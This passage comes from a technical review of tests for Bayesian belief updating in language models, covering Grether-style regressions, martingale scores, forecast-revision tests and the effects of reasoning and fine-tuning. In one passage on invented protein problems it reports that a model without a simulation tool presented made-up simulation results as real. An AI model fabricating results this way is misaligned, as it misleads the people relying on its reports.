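Vitali and Banaji attribute the zeros to rigid, rule-based thinking, but rounding could also contribute. If a model's estimate is that 0.4% of flight attendants talk to air traffic control, its answer rounded to a whole percentage is also 0%. If all pilots do, the true likelihood ratio is 250, and with an even prior the correct posterior probability that the person is a pilot is 99.6%.

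The order of the questions also mattered. In a similar task about a doctor and a nurse, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were exactly 100% when it stated the percentages first. When it stated them last, the median posterior was 95%. On the log-odds scale, 100% counts as a perfect update and 95% as one that is infinitely too small.

A better test would use evidence that is fairly common under both claims, or ask how many flight attendants in 10,000 talk to air traffic control. Before running any test, a researcher can calculate what a reasoner with a beta of 0.5 would answer. If that answer matches the Bayesian's, the test can't detect base-rate neglect.

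### One belief, several readouts

In the items that Jhang used for *Hearsay or Fact?*, the model reads a description of a scene and judges how likely a further statement about it is. A new sentence then makes the statement either more or less likely. When models gave one probability, all 15 model setups moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 points. Jhang also had them give five estimates with weights and took the weighted average:

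| Model | Average movement, one estimate (points) | Average movement, five estimates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 |

The five-estimate format would make OLMo-2-7B's under-reaction look far worse, even though the evidence is the same. Averaging scattered estimates pulls the result toward the middle, but this doesn't fully explain the effect. When Jhang used only the highest-weighted estimate, Qwen3-8B's loss of movement shrank from 7.9 to 4.6 points, but OLMo-2-7B's stayed at about 14.

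Asking for one estimate has the opposite problem. 42% of OLMo-2-7B's single estimates were either 5% or lower or 95% or higher, compared with 5% of its five-estimate averages. The correct size of these updates isn't known, so the study can't show which format comes closer to it.

Jhang's other study included problems with a known Bayesian answer. Asking for weights along with the five estimates raised the average error by 2.75 points. Weighting the average of the same five estimates made a difference of only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights changed the estimates themselves.

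The way the prompt introduces the evidence also affects how far models move. In 13 of the 15 setups in *Hearsay or Fact?*, models moved 2 to 9 points less when the new sentence began "Someone said that" than when it began "Here is something else you learned". Discounting hearsay is sensible, but this effect is another reason to keep the message's wording the same in every cell.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other locations, either separately or all in one prompt. The separate answers were more faithful to the data, while the joint answers were more consistent with one another but broke the stated shape of the curve more often. Warning the models that many curves would fit the data widened the spread of the separate answers but had much less effect on the joint ones.

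A model's belief can seem to change without new evidence if the model gives its prior in one format and its posterior in another. A model that gives many probabilities in one reply can also make them consistent with each other, so it may look more Bayesian than it would if asked for each one in a separate conversation.

Some differences between readouts disappear when a model writes out its work. In the coin experiments by Li and colleagues, the smaller models' stated estimates barely followed a record of 64 tosses, but Qwen3-8B's followed it with a slope of 0.96 after the model wrote out its count of the heads. Li and colleagues also interpret a token-probability readout only when the permitted answers have at least 30% of the total probability. If "heads" and "tails" together have a 2% chance of coming next, the ratio between them may be a poor measure of the model's beliefs about the coin.

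No readout is clearly the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons of stated probabilities with token probabilities had conflicting results, and that which readout does better can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead infer a belief from many responses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, including requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number, the latent belief, influences all 16 answers. If the answers do reflect a single latent belief, then a belief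 inferred from some of them should predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive value of the belief inferred from all the other responses, but it did much worse for weak models.

This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability contains most of the information about its latent belief, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. Smolin and Wilder's method assumes that they are equal on average. If a model moved every probability it stated toward 50%, the method's estimates of its latent beliefs would move toward 50% too, and the order of the cases would stay the same.

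The data on decisions provide a partial check. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was above a threshold, such as 5%. If a model acted on its true belief but reported 5% as 14%, it would seem to start acting at 14%. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the stated thresholds. This suggests that squeezing is a smaller problem for strong models, although a model that based its decisions on the squeezed number would also seem to follow the thresholds.

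Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning, not from noise in the readout. If a model reasons before it states a prior, two new conversations may therefore produce somewhat different beliefs. The instrument still measures the model's typical belief, but not how the belief in a single conversation responds to evidence.

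### Puzzles the model has seen before

In a classic psychology puzzle, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and the rest are green. A witness who identifies the color correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%, though many people say 80%. The puzzle is in so many textbooks that a language model could answer 41% from memory. Changing the numbers separates memory from updating:

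| Version | Bayesian | Ignores the base rate | Remembers the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% blue, witness 80% accurate | 41% | 80% | 41% |
| 40% blue, witness 90% accurate | 86% | 90% | 41% |
| 5% blue, witness 60% accurate | 7% | 60% | 41% |

A model that remembers the answer looks perfectly Bayesian on the original puzzle alone, but its alpha and beta over many versions are both 0. A model might instead remember the lesson of the puzzle, that the answer is lower than the witness's accuracy. A version with 60% blue cabs and the original witness tests for this, because the right answer, 86%, is higher than the witness's accuracy.

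The cover story should change too, since familiar wording may prompt a model to use a method it wouldn't use elsewhere. If a model handles new numbers in the cab story but fails when the same numbers describe a faulty factory sensor, its success with cabs is weak evidence of how it updates in general.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, state that a model's predictions can be used only if the test material does not overlap with its training data. One way to ensure this is to use material written after the model's training ended. They also cite examples of how narrow a model's success can be. In one, a model reliably calculated (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed on (7/5)x + 31.

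That example comes from 2024, and newer models may do better. Reasoning models calculated exact posteriors for proteins that Filbry and colleagues invented, so the models can't have memorized those answers.

A failure on an altered puzzle doesn't prove that the original success came from memory. The new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, so the altered versions should require arithmetic about as hard as the original's. A new story can also bring in real-world knowledge. If a prompt gives a prevalence of 30% for a disease that the model's training data describes as rare, the model may use a lower figure and appear to neglect the stated base rate. Invented diseases, companies and animals avoid this problem.

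## Tests that work without a known likelihood

The Grether regression works only when the researcher knows exactly how strong each signal is, as when an experimenter draws balls from urns. Nobody knows this for a news report or a witness's story. Four tests don't require it, because they compare an update with something a researcher can observe: the prior, the uncertainty that the update removed, the eventual outcome, or the model's own estimates of the likelihoods. Each can show that a model updates wrongly, but narrowing down the cause usually takes more than one.

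### Predicting the update from the prior

Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. A Bayesian's average future belief therefore equals their present one, whatever evidence arrives, which is called the martingale property. A belief of 0.8 will often rise a little and sometimes fall a lot, but the changes must average to zero.

*Martingale Score* tests for this with a regression over many questions:

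posterior − prior = constant + M × prior

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which is 0 for a Bayesian. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. If M is negative, beliefs drift back toward the middle.

The researchers applied the test to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a question in writing, and to debates between two copies of a model. The questions came from forecasting sites, from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view, and from machine-learning conference submissions, which the model had to accept or reject. They ran six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with no system prompt, with a prompt urging them to doubt their opinion, and with a prompt telling them to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o then read the reasoning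 and gave a probability after each step.

With chain of thought, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. At 0.037, two forecasts that start 60 points apart are about 2 points further apart after one step. DeepSeek R1 showed less of this effect than the other models. Debate also reduced it. For forecasts, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, but none of the 18 was statistically significant.

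The prompts had surprisingly little effect on M, which averaged 0.082 when the prompt told models to argue only for their existing belief and 0.072 when it told them to doubt themselves. All three negative chain-of-thought scores came from the one-sided prompt, on the conference papers. If M measures entrenchment, that prompt should have produced the most positive scores.

Combinations with an M further from zero, in either direction, tended to have worse Brier scores. For forecasts with chain of thought, an M of 0 went with a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, while an M of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. The researchers conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy, although they acknowledge they didn't establish the link for conference papers.

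At least part of the link may have a simpler cause. Forecasts with a Brier score around 0.25 contain little useful information, and moving them further from 50% makes them worse, whatever the reason for the move. If events happen half the time regardless of the forecast, moving every forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the score from 0.26 to 0.29.

### What a positive slope means

To see which biases the slope picks up, suppose that half of a set of claims have a prior of 0.8 and half have a prior of 0.2. The priors are calibrated, so 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are true. Each claim then gets one 80%-accurate signal. For a claim at 0.8, the signal is favorable 68% of the time. A reasoner with an alpha of 0.71 moves to 0.915 after a favorable signal and 0.599 after an unfavorable one, for an average of 0.814. By symmetry, its claims at 0.2 fall to an average of 0.186. The gap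 between the groups was 0.6 and has grown by 0.027, which gives a slope of about 0.05.

| Reasoner | Average belief after starting at 0.8 | Slope M |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.800 | 0 |
| Under-reaction (alpha 0.71) | 0.814 | +0.05 |
| Prior-consistent weighting (kappa −0.29) | 0.832 | +0.11 |
| Prior overweighting (beta 1.29) | 0.844 | +0.15 |
| Over-reaction (alpha 1.29) | 0.781 | −0.06 |
| Base-rate neglect (beta 0.7) | 0.748 | −0.17 |
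| Ignores all evidence (alpha 0) | 0.800 | 0 |
| Both weights too low (alpha 0.5, beta 0.91) | 0.800 | 0 |

A positive slope is consistent with three different biases, only one of which involves treating contrary evidence unfairly. A slope of 0 doesn't guarantee good updating either, because a reasoner that never changes its mind also has a slope of 0.

A perfect updater can also fail the martingale test. The martingale property concerns what a reasoner itself expects, so a test over real questions works only if the priors are calibrated. Suppose that claims given 80% are true only 60% of the time, and claims given 20% are true 40% of the time. A reasoner that applies Bayes' rule correctly will then get more signals against its initial leaning than it expected, and its slope will be −0.18, almost the same as for base-rate neglect. If its priors are too cautious instead, so that claims given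 80% are true 90% of the time, the slope is +0.09 and the reasoner looks entrenched.

It is also unclear whose beliefs the chain-of-thought results describe. The prompt asks the judge for its own probability as an independent observer, starting before it has read any of the reasoning. Suppose GPT-4o, as judge, starts at 0.6 on some question and then reads a confident argument by DeepSeek R1, which leans the same way but more strongly. GPT-4o moves up because it has learned what R1 thinks. If this happens on most questions, M will be positive even though R1 never changed its mind.

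To check the judge, GPT-4o, the researchers compared its probabilities with those from three other models and two people, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. This agreement shows that the readers interpret the text similarly, but not that the model that wrote it held the beliefs they inferred.

The widespread positive slopes suggest that written reasoning tends to push a reader toward whichever answer looked likelier at the start. The test cannot establish that this is confirmation bias, especially since no outside evidence arrives during chain of thought.

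### Data drawn from the model's own predictions

One way to avoid the calibration problem is to let the model generate the data. Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes did this in 2024, in an early and much-cited test of whether language models are Bayesian. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Falck's team found violations of the martingale property on synthetic tasks such as generating random numbers, and concluded that language models aren't Bayesian in general.

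Kim and colleagues applied the test to multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 40%. The model samples an answer from its own probabilities, reads that answer, and then answers the same question again. The sampled answer adds no information about the question, so the probability of C may change in any one run, but its average over many runs should stay at 40%. The model doesn't need to be calibrated for this test to work, because the sampled answers come from the same probabilities being tested.

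For Llama-3.1-8B on a common-sense question, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt contained five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues compare the drift to a warm-up phase and note that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it.

The drift may partly come from the unusual prompt, which asks for a list of answers and shows an example list with several different letters. A model might vary its answers to make its list look like the example. However, Kim and colleagues conclude from their own analysis that models take only the layout from the example.

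Other researchers have studied the order of the data, which shouldn't matter to a Bayesian when it carries no information. Filbry and colleagues cite a 2026 result that models are Bayesian only on average over the possible orderings of a prompt. Tests of this kind can show that a model's predictions are inconsistent with each other, but they can't estimate alpha, because a model's own samples aren't evidence about the world.

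### Belief movement and uncertainty

A Bayesian who keeps changing their mind should be getting somewhere. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, made this intuition into a test. For a claim that is either true or false, the two quantities are:

movement = (new belief − old belief)²

uncertainty = belief × (1 − belief)

For a Bayesian, the total movement over a series of updates equals, on average, the total fall in uncertainty. If a belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.7, the movement is 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.34. Uncertainty falls only from 0.25 to 0.21, so the excess movement is 0.30. If a belief climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in four equal steps, the movement is 0.04 and uncertainty falls by 0.16, so the excess is −0.12. Either series could happen to a Bayesian by chance, but over many series the excesses should cancel out.

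The test looks quite different from the Martingale Score, but a little algebra shows how close they are. For a single update:

movement − fall in uncertainty = (new belief − old belief) × (1 − 2 × old belief)

The second factor is negative when the old belief is above 50% and positive when it is below. The excess is therefore positive when a belief moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away. In the example with priors of 0.2 and 0.8, every reasoner with a nonzero M has excess movement of the opposite sign. The same confusions between biases remain, as does the problem of miscalibrated priors.

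The formula also shows that a single update from an even prior always has an excess of 0, however large the update is. An even prior is best for measuring alpha when the likelihood is known, but a model that starts from one must receive a second signal before this test can detect any error.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, from September 2026, used both tests on models that choose laboratory experiments. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models tried to find the best protein, catalyst or reaction recipe in a large set of combinations. In each round, they proposed a batch of candidates and then saw the measured results, usually for ten rounds. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning at each step and estimated the probability they assigned to each ingredient being in the best recipe. The researchers also inferred beliefs from the candidates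 the models chose, and the two sets of beliefs correlated at 0.76.

In the researchers' analysis of beliefs, M was negative and excess movement was positive for every model and dataset. They conclude that the models overreact to data and don't entrench. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones.

The two tests agree, but they don't support the conclusion independently, because both depend on the covariance between the old beliefs and the updates. When a belief is spread over several options, excess movement is proportional to the negative of this covariance. M is the same covariance divided by the variance of the old beliefs. When both are calculated from the same numbers, they can't disagree about the direction unless the corrections for noise make them differ.

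Those corrections are the study's most useful contribution. Random error in the measured beliefs looks like over-reaction in both tests, just as it looks like base-rate neglect in a Grether regression. The researchers simulated a perfect Bayesian with about as much noise as they found in the judge's readings, and it scored −0.035 on M and +0.024 on excess movement. To correct M, they used the belief from one step earlier as an instrument. To correct excess movement, they estimated the noise from how strongly consecutive changes reversed each other and subtracted it. With these corrections, the simulated Bayesian scored +0.002 on M and −0.001 on excess movement.

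The correction to excess movement is probably conservative, because it also removes some of the reversals that occur when a model truly over-reacts and then swings back. The correction to M is less safe because it assumes that the judge's errors at different steps are unrelated. Noise pushes M downward, so it can't explain why the earlier chain-of-thought scores were positive, and the true slopes may be larger than the published ones.

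The biochemistry results are good evidence against entrenchment in this setting, but weaker evidence that alpha is above 1. Base-rate neglect produces the same signs, and the researchers' own description, that the first batch overwrites most of the prior, sounds more like a low beta. Bad priors could also contribute. In one version of the task, the prompt replaced the chemistry with meaningless labels such as car brands and animals. A model has no good reason to favor any of these before it sees data, so it should quickly drop any preference it does have.

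### Forecast errors and revisions

When outcomes are known, a researcher can ask whether a forecaster's latest change of mind predicts their next mistake. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko made this test standard in research on economic forecasts. The regression is:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

For a rational forecaster, b is 0, because they already knew about the revision when they made the new forecast and could have corrected for it. A negative b means upward revisions tend to overshoot, which is a sign of over-reaction, while a positive b means revisions tend to be too small.

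If the old forecast was right and every revision is w times the proper size, then b = 1/w − 1. Revisions of half the proper size give a b of +1, and revisions of twice the proper size give a b of −0.5.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on Qwen3-32B, using an experiment that Afrouzi and colleagues had designed for people. The model saw 40 values of a random series and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again. It therefore forecast each value twice, first two periods ahead and then one period ahead. Each new value in a series equals the last one multiplied by a constant, called the persistence, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 20. If the persistence is 0, the values are unrelated and the best forecast is always 0, and if it is 1, the best forecast is the last value.

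The model over-reacted at all six levels of persistence. Gao and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference, and a paragraph that described extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it helped somewhat. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples with the best possible forecast as the answer. These are the estimates of b:

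| Persistence | Original model | With a warning about extrapolation | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

None of the estimates after fine-tuning differs significantly from 0. By the formula above, b = −0.260 corresponds to revisions 1.35 times the proper size. Like the original model, people over-react most when persistence is low.

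The top row is hard to interpret, though, because with a persistence of 0 the proper revision is always 0, which leaves no scale for judging the size of the actual revisions. Two unrelated, equally variable forecasts give a b of −0.5 on average, whether they miss by 20 or by 1. The original model's forecasts had standard deviations of 19 and 21, about the same as the series itself. Unrelated forecasts with those standard deviations would give a b of −0.44, close to the actual −0.456. So we can conclude from the estimate that the forecasts were responding to noise, but not how strongly.

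This also affects how successful fine-tuning appears. At a persistence of 0, fine-tuning greatly improved the one-period forecasts, reducing their standard deviation from 19 to 4. The two-period forecasts improved much less. They still had a standard deviation of 12 and averaged 6 instead of 0. Those errors make the revisions more variable, which pushes b toward 0. If the two-period forecasts had improved as much as the one-period forecasts, b would probably have stayed near −0.5, and the better model would have looked just as biased as the original.

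Gao and colleagues also had the model forecast next month's returns for companies in the S&P 500 from the previous twelve months. If a stock had returned 10 points more than another in the latest month, the original model forecast 3.9 points more for it. With the warning, the difference was 2.3 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on real returns from 2001 to 2011, it forecast 1.2 points less. In the actual data from 2016 to 2024, such a stock returned about 0.5 points less the next month, though this estimate is imprecise. The fine-tuned model had learned that returns tend to reverse, but it seems to have overestimated how much.

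Not all models over-react in this task. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), which also used the questions of Afrouzi and colleagues, found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made largely rational short-term forecasts but showed human-like biases in their longer-term ones. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues asked for the change from the last value instead of the value itself. They did this to mirror how people anchor on the latest point in a graph, so the prompt may have encouraged some of the bias they were measuring.

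A negative b can come from an alpha above 1 or a beta below 1, and random errors in the forecasts also lower b. But b is informative when combined with M. In the example with priors of 0.2 and 0.8, b is +0.39 when alpha is 0.71, +0.24 when kappa is −0.29, and +0.14 when beta is 1.29. The order of these three cases is reversed on M. For the reasoner with an alpha of 0.5 and a beta of 0.91, whose errors M does not detect at all, b is +0.86.

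The combination can also reveal miscalibrated priors. M and b have the same sign for each of the five single biases in the table of slopes, but opposite signs for the perfect updater with miscalibrated priors. When its priors are overconfident, M is −0.18 and b is +0.46. When they are overly cautious, M is +0.09 and b is −0.31. At least in this simple case, opposite signs therefore suggest that the priors are miscalibrated. The forecasting questions in *Martingale Score* have known outcomes, so researchers could run this check on them.

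### Likelihoods taken from the model itself

A language model can supply the missing likelihoods, because it assigns a probability to any text. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* uses this to compare two quantities:

expected update = ln(probability of the evidence given A / probability of the evidence given B)

observed update = posterior log-odds − prior log-odds

In one example, the possible authors are Jane Austen and William Shakespeare, and the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers." The researchers got the expected update by measuring how much more probable the evidence is after "My favourite author is Jane Austen" than after "My favourite author is William Shakespeare." They got the observed update by putting the evidence first and measuring how it changed the odds on the two names.

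The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates, computed here over 6,460 combinations of evidence, context and rival answers. The researchers chose a correlation instead of the average squared difference because the latter favors uninformative models. A model that gives every word the same probability has expected and observed updates of 0, so its squared error is 0, the best possible score.

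But a correlation can't reveal alpha, which cancels out if every observed update is alpha times the expected one:

correlation = alpha × variance of expected / (SD of expected × alpha × SD of expected) = 1

This holds for any positive alpha, and a constant lean cancels as well.

The coefficient rose with size in models from five families, the largest model having about 15 billion parameters. Its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.91. These models were trained only to predict text, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. It shows that larger models' updates follow their own likelihoods more closely, but not that the updates are the right size.

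The paper also reports the slope of observed on expected updates, which is needed to judge the size of the updates. A Bayesian's slope is 1, and every model's was lower. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a coefficient of 0.74 and a slope of 0.46, and the largest model, from the Qwen 2.5 family, had a slope of 0.48.

The slope of 0.46 probably underestimates alpha, because noise in the expected updates lowers the slope. If noise in the model's own likelihoods accounted for all of the scatter, the true alpha would be the slope divided by the squared correlation, or 0.84. So the model under-reacts relative to those likelihoods, but perhaps only slightly. The slope was also lower when the evidence was less probable text. Long or unusual sentences can differ in probability for reasons of style that have little to do with the author, and a model would be right to discount such differences.

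Asking a model to state its likelihoods avoids the problem of style but brings its own errors. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* got poor results when it asked directly for the log-likelihood ratio. It did better by asking for two scores from 0 to 10: how typical the evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be otherwise. It then added 0.5 to each score and took the logarithm of their ratio. This limits the likelihood ratio for any piece of evidence to 21 to 1, which prevents the worst exaggerations. Whichever method supplies the likelihoods, the test checks only consistency, so a model with badly mistaken likelihoods can pass, as it can with the method that Atwell and colleagues used to study sycophancy.

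Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied the coefficient to games in which a model has to infer a hidden fact, such as which of two types of opponent it faces. They calculated the expected updates from the rules of each game or a model of how its players behave, instead of from the language model. For example, if one type plays action A 70% of the time and the other 40%, the log-odds on the first type should rise by ln(0.7/0.4), or 0.56, each time the opponent plays A. They measured the language models' beliefs both by asking for them and by using probes, which are simple statistical models that predict the hidden fact from a language model's internal activations.

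The probed beliefs were more Bayesian than the stated ones in early rounds, but both became less Bayesian as play went on. In repeated two-action games, the coefficient for the probed beliefs fell to less than half its starting value by round 10. In a poker game and a social deduction game, it fell that far in three turns. For Llama 3.1 70B in the two-action games, the slope was about 1 in early rounds and lower later, which Sobotka and colleagues interpret as growing under-reaction.

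Base-rate neglect could produce the same decline. The observed update is the posterior log-odds minus the full prior log-odds, so if a model discounts its prior, the loss counts as part of its response to the new evidence. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 90% of the time and the other 10%, and a model starts undecided, gives new evidence its full weight (an alpha of 1) and discounts its prior (a beta of 0.8). In the first round, there is no prior to discount, so the slope and the correlation are both 1. As the model's belief in the right type grows, the discount takes away more of what each new action adds. By the tenth round, the slope is 0.45 and the correlation is 0.70, although alpha is still 1. The likelihoods in the two-action games are known, so a Grether regression could show which bias is responsible.

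## Effects of reasoning and training on updating

Language models tend to score better on updating problems when they are newer, reason in writing or have had special training. But a better score doesn't show which bias has shrunk, and a remedy can remove a bias completely without improving the score.

Suppose a model gives too little weight to both its prior and the evidence, with an alpha and a beta of 0.6. It judges many claims, each with a well-calibrated prior of 0.8. It gets one signal per claim, and each signal is 80% accurate, so the signal supports the claim 68% of the time.

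| Model | Signal supports the claim | Signal contradicts it | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Before any remedy | 0.84 | 0.50 | 6.8 |
| Alpha repaired, beta still 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 7.0 |
| Beta repaired, alpha still 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 7.0 |

Before either bias is repaired, the two cancel out whenever the signal contradicts the prior. Repairing only one stops this cancellation, so the average error rises slightly. A researcher who tried each repair separately and looked only at the average error would reject both, although together they would make the model perfectly Bayesian.

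### Newer and larger models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Pietro Bini and three co-authors tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 on sixteen questions from psychology experiments on people. Six questions were about preferences, such as loss aversion, and ten were about beliefs. Each model answered each question 100 times.

On the belief questions, newer models gave the rational answer 41 percentage points more often than older ones of similar scale, and large models gave it 24 points more often than small ones. Gemini 1.0 Pro was mostly rational on two of the ten questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro on all ten. On the preference questions, newer models gave the rational answer 23 points less often than older ones and the typical human answer more often.

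Only two of the ten belief questions, labeled base-rate neglect and confirmation bias, concern biases in the extended equation. Of the other eight, three are about sample size, two about overconfidence, and one each about anchoring, the gambler's fallacy and the conjunction fallacy (rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone).

The base-rate question comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 paper. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B answered it correctly every time, and Claude 3 Opus never did, but one question isn't enough to estimate beta. The confirmation-bias question is Wason's card puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. It measures how someone looks for evidence, so it provides little information about kappa. Both questions are also standard textbook examples, so a larger model may answer them correctly because it remembers more textbooks.

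None of the ten questions compares good news with bad news. Asymmetric updating requires a preference, and newer models make choices more like people's, so gamma may not improve along with the belief answers. It is unknown whether those choices affect how the models weigh evidence.

Bini's team also told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use the expected utility framework. This raised the share of rational answers to the belief questions by 3.3 percentage points, which was only marginally significant. The weak effect is not surprising, since expected utility is a rule for choosing between options given existing beliefs and doesn't cover how to update them.

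More information didn't reliably help either. In the forecasting task, the large models became more biased when the prompt gave them the exact formula behind the series.

### What written reasoning changes

Filbry and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in three open models, in two settings. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing an old model with a new one, because those differ in many other ways.

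The gain from reasoning can be large. In one example from the invented protein world, Gemma-4-31B started with four equally likely proteins and saw the result of one experiment. That result was 29 times as likely for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. The correct probability of Xylocorein was 0.967. The model answered 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it. For this pair of proteins, alpha rose from 0.17 to 1.

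Even here, a single alpha doesn't describe the answer the model gave without reasoning. An alpha of 0.17 for every comparison would have left one of the other two proteins, Thalassogen, with a probability of about 3.5%, but the model gave it 0.000. The model correctly dismissed the implausible candidates but was far too cautious about the remaining rival.

In the second setting, a model played 20 Questions to identify an animal. Nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for all animals, so Filbry and colleagues compared the model's beliefs with those implied by its own answers about each animal. In both settings, models without reasoning ended up giving the true answer at least 30 points less probability than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning narrowed the gap in 20 Questions, and in the protein world it let Gemma-4-31B match the Bayesian.

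The gain in 20 Questions is harder to interpret because the readout changed too. Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated numbers for models with it. In the protein world, they used stated numbers for both.

Their main measure of accuracy, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they differ, but it doesn't show whether a model updated too little or too much. If a model starts at 0.50 and the right answer is 0.80, answers of 0.67 and 0.90 both score 0.044, although the first implies an alpha of 0.5 and the second an alpha of 1.6. The missing direction doesn't matter when the score is close to 0, as it was for the reasoning models on the simpler protein problems, but it does matter for the models without reasoning.

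Reasoning alone wasn't enough when the likelihoods had no exact formula. In one such problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it reported made-up results. Its answer for one protein was 0.847, when the correct answer was 0.261. With access to Python, it ran the simulation and answered 0.266.

The protein prompts also restated the original prior and every result so far before each answer. The models therefore never had to carry their own beliefs from one step to the next, which is where the compounding discount on earlier evidence would appear.

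In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed seven models a series of letters, usually 40, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Every position in the series should affect the answer equally, so they used a regression to estimate how much each one actually did.

When models answered directly, the last letters counted far more than the rest. A beta below 1 at every turn would have this effect, because each turn would discount the earlier letters again, but it wouldn't explain why the first few letters counted slightly more than the middle ones. When the models reasoned before answering, the weights became nearly equal. Both answers followed the same conversation, so the improvement must have come after the last letter arrived.

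In the examples that Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back and counted the letters again. This fits the earlier finding that writing out the counts of coin tosses restores the weight models give to old evidence. Reasoning seems to help by replacing the update with a fresh calculation from the whole record, which should work only while the record is still in the prompt. When the models practiced over ten games with feedback but no reasoning, they relied even more on the latest letters and became more confident as their answers got worse.

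*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing before-and-after coefficients. In its game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Eight models played at both low and high reasoning effort.

Guiomar and colleagues fitted a forgetting rate to each player's choices. With a positive rate f, the weight of all earlier evidence shrinks to e^(−f) times its previous value each round, which is the same as updating with a beta of e^(−f) and an alpha of 1. A rate of 0.22 therefore corresponds to a beta of 0.80. A negative rate means that later evidence counts for less, whichever button it favors, so it differs from a negative kappa even though it may look like confirmation bias.

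More reasoning usually moved the rate toward the Bayesian value of 0, from above or below. It also improved how models judged evidence much more than how they gathered it. The success rate lost to bad judgment fell by 10.9 percentage points, while the success rate lost to pressing uninformative buttons fell by 3.0.

However, the fit can't identify alpha, because a player who under-reacts to evidence but picks decisively makes the same choices as one who weighs the evidence correctly but picks hesitantly. The fit includes a second parameter for how decisively a player picks the likeliest button, and this also rose with reasoning. The four buttons always started out equally likely, so the game also doesn't test how models weigh a stated base rate.

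These gains all come from problems in which the evidence is a number, a letter or a color. With ordinary text, a model has to interpret the evidence before it can calculate anything. Prior-consistent weighting or a preference could bias that interpretation, and correct arithmetic afterward wouldn't remove the bias. The drift toward the initial answer in chain-of-thought reasoning, whatever its cause, is a reason for caution about extending the results on urns and proteins to arguments and news.

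### Training on an ideal Bayesian's guesses

Reasoning takes time and computing power on every question, so it would be useful to train a model to update well without it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu et al., 2025) did this by training models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule.

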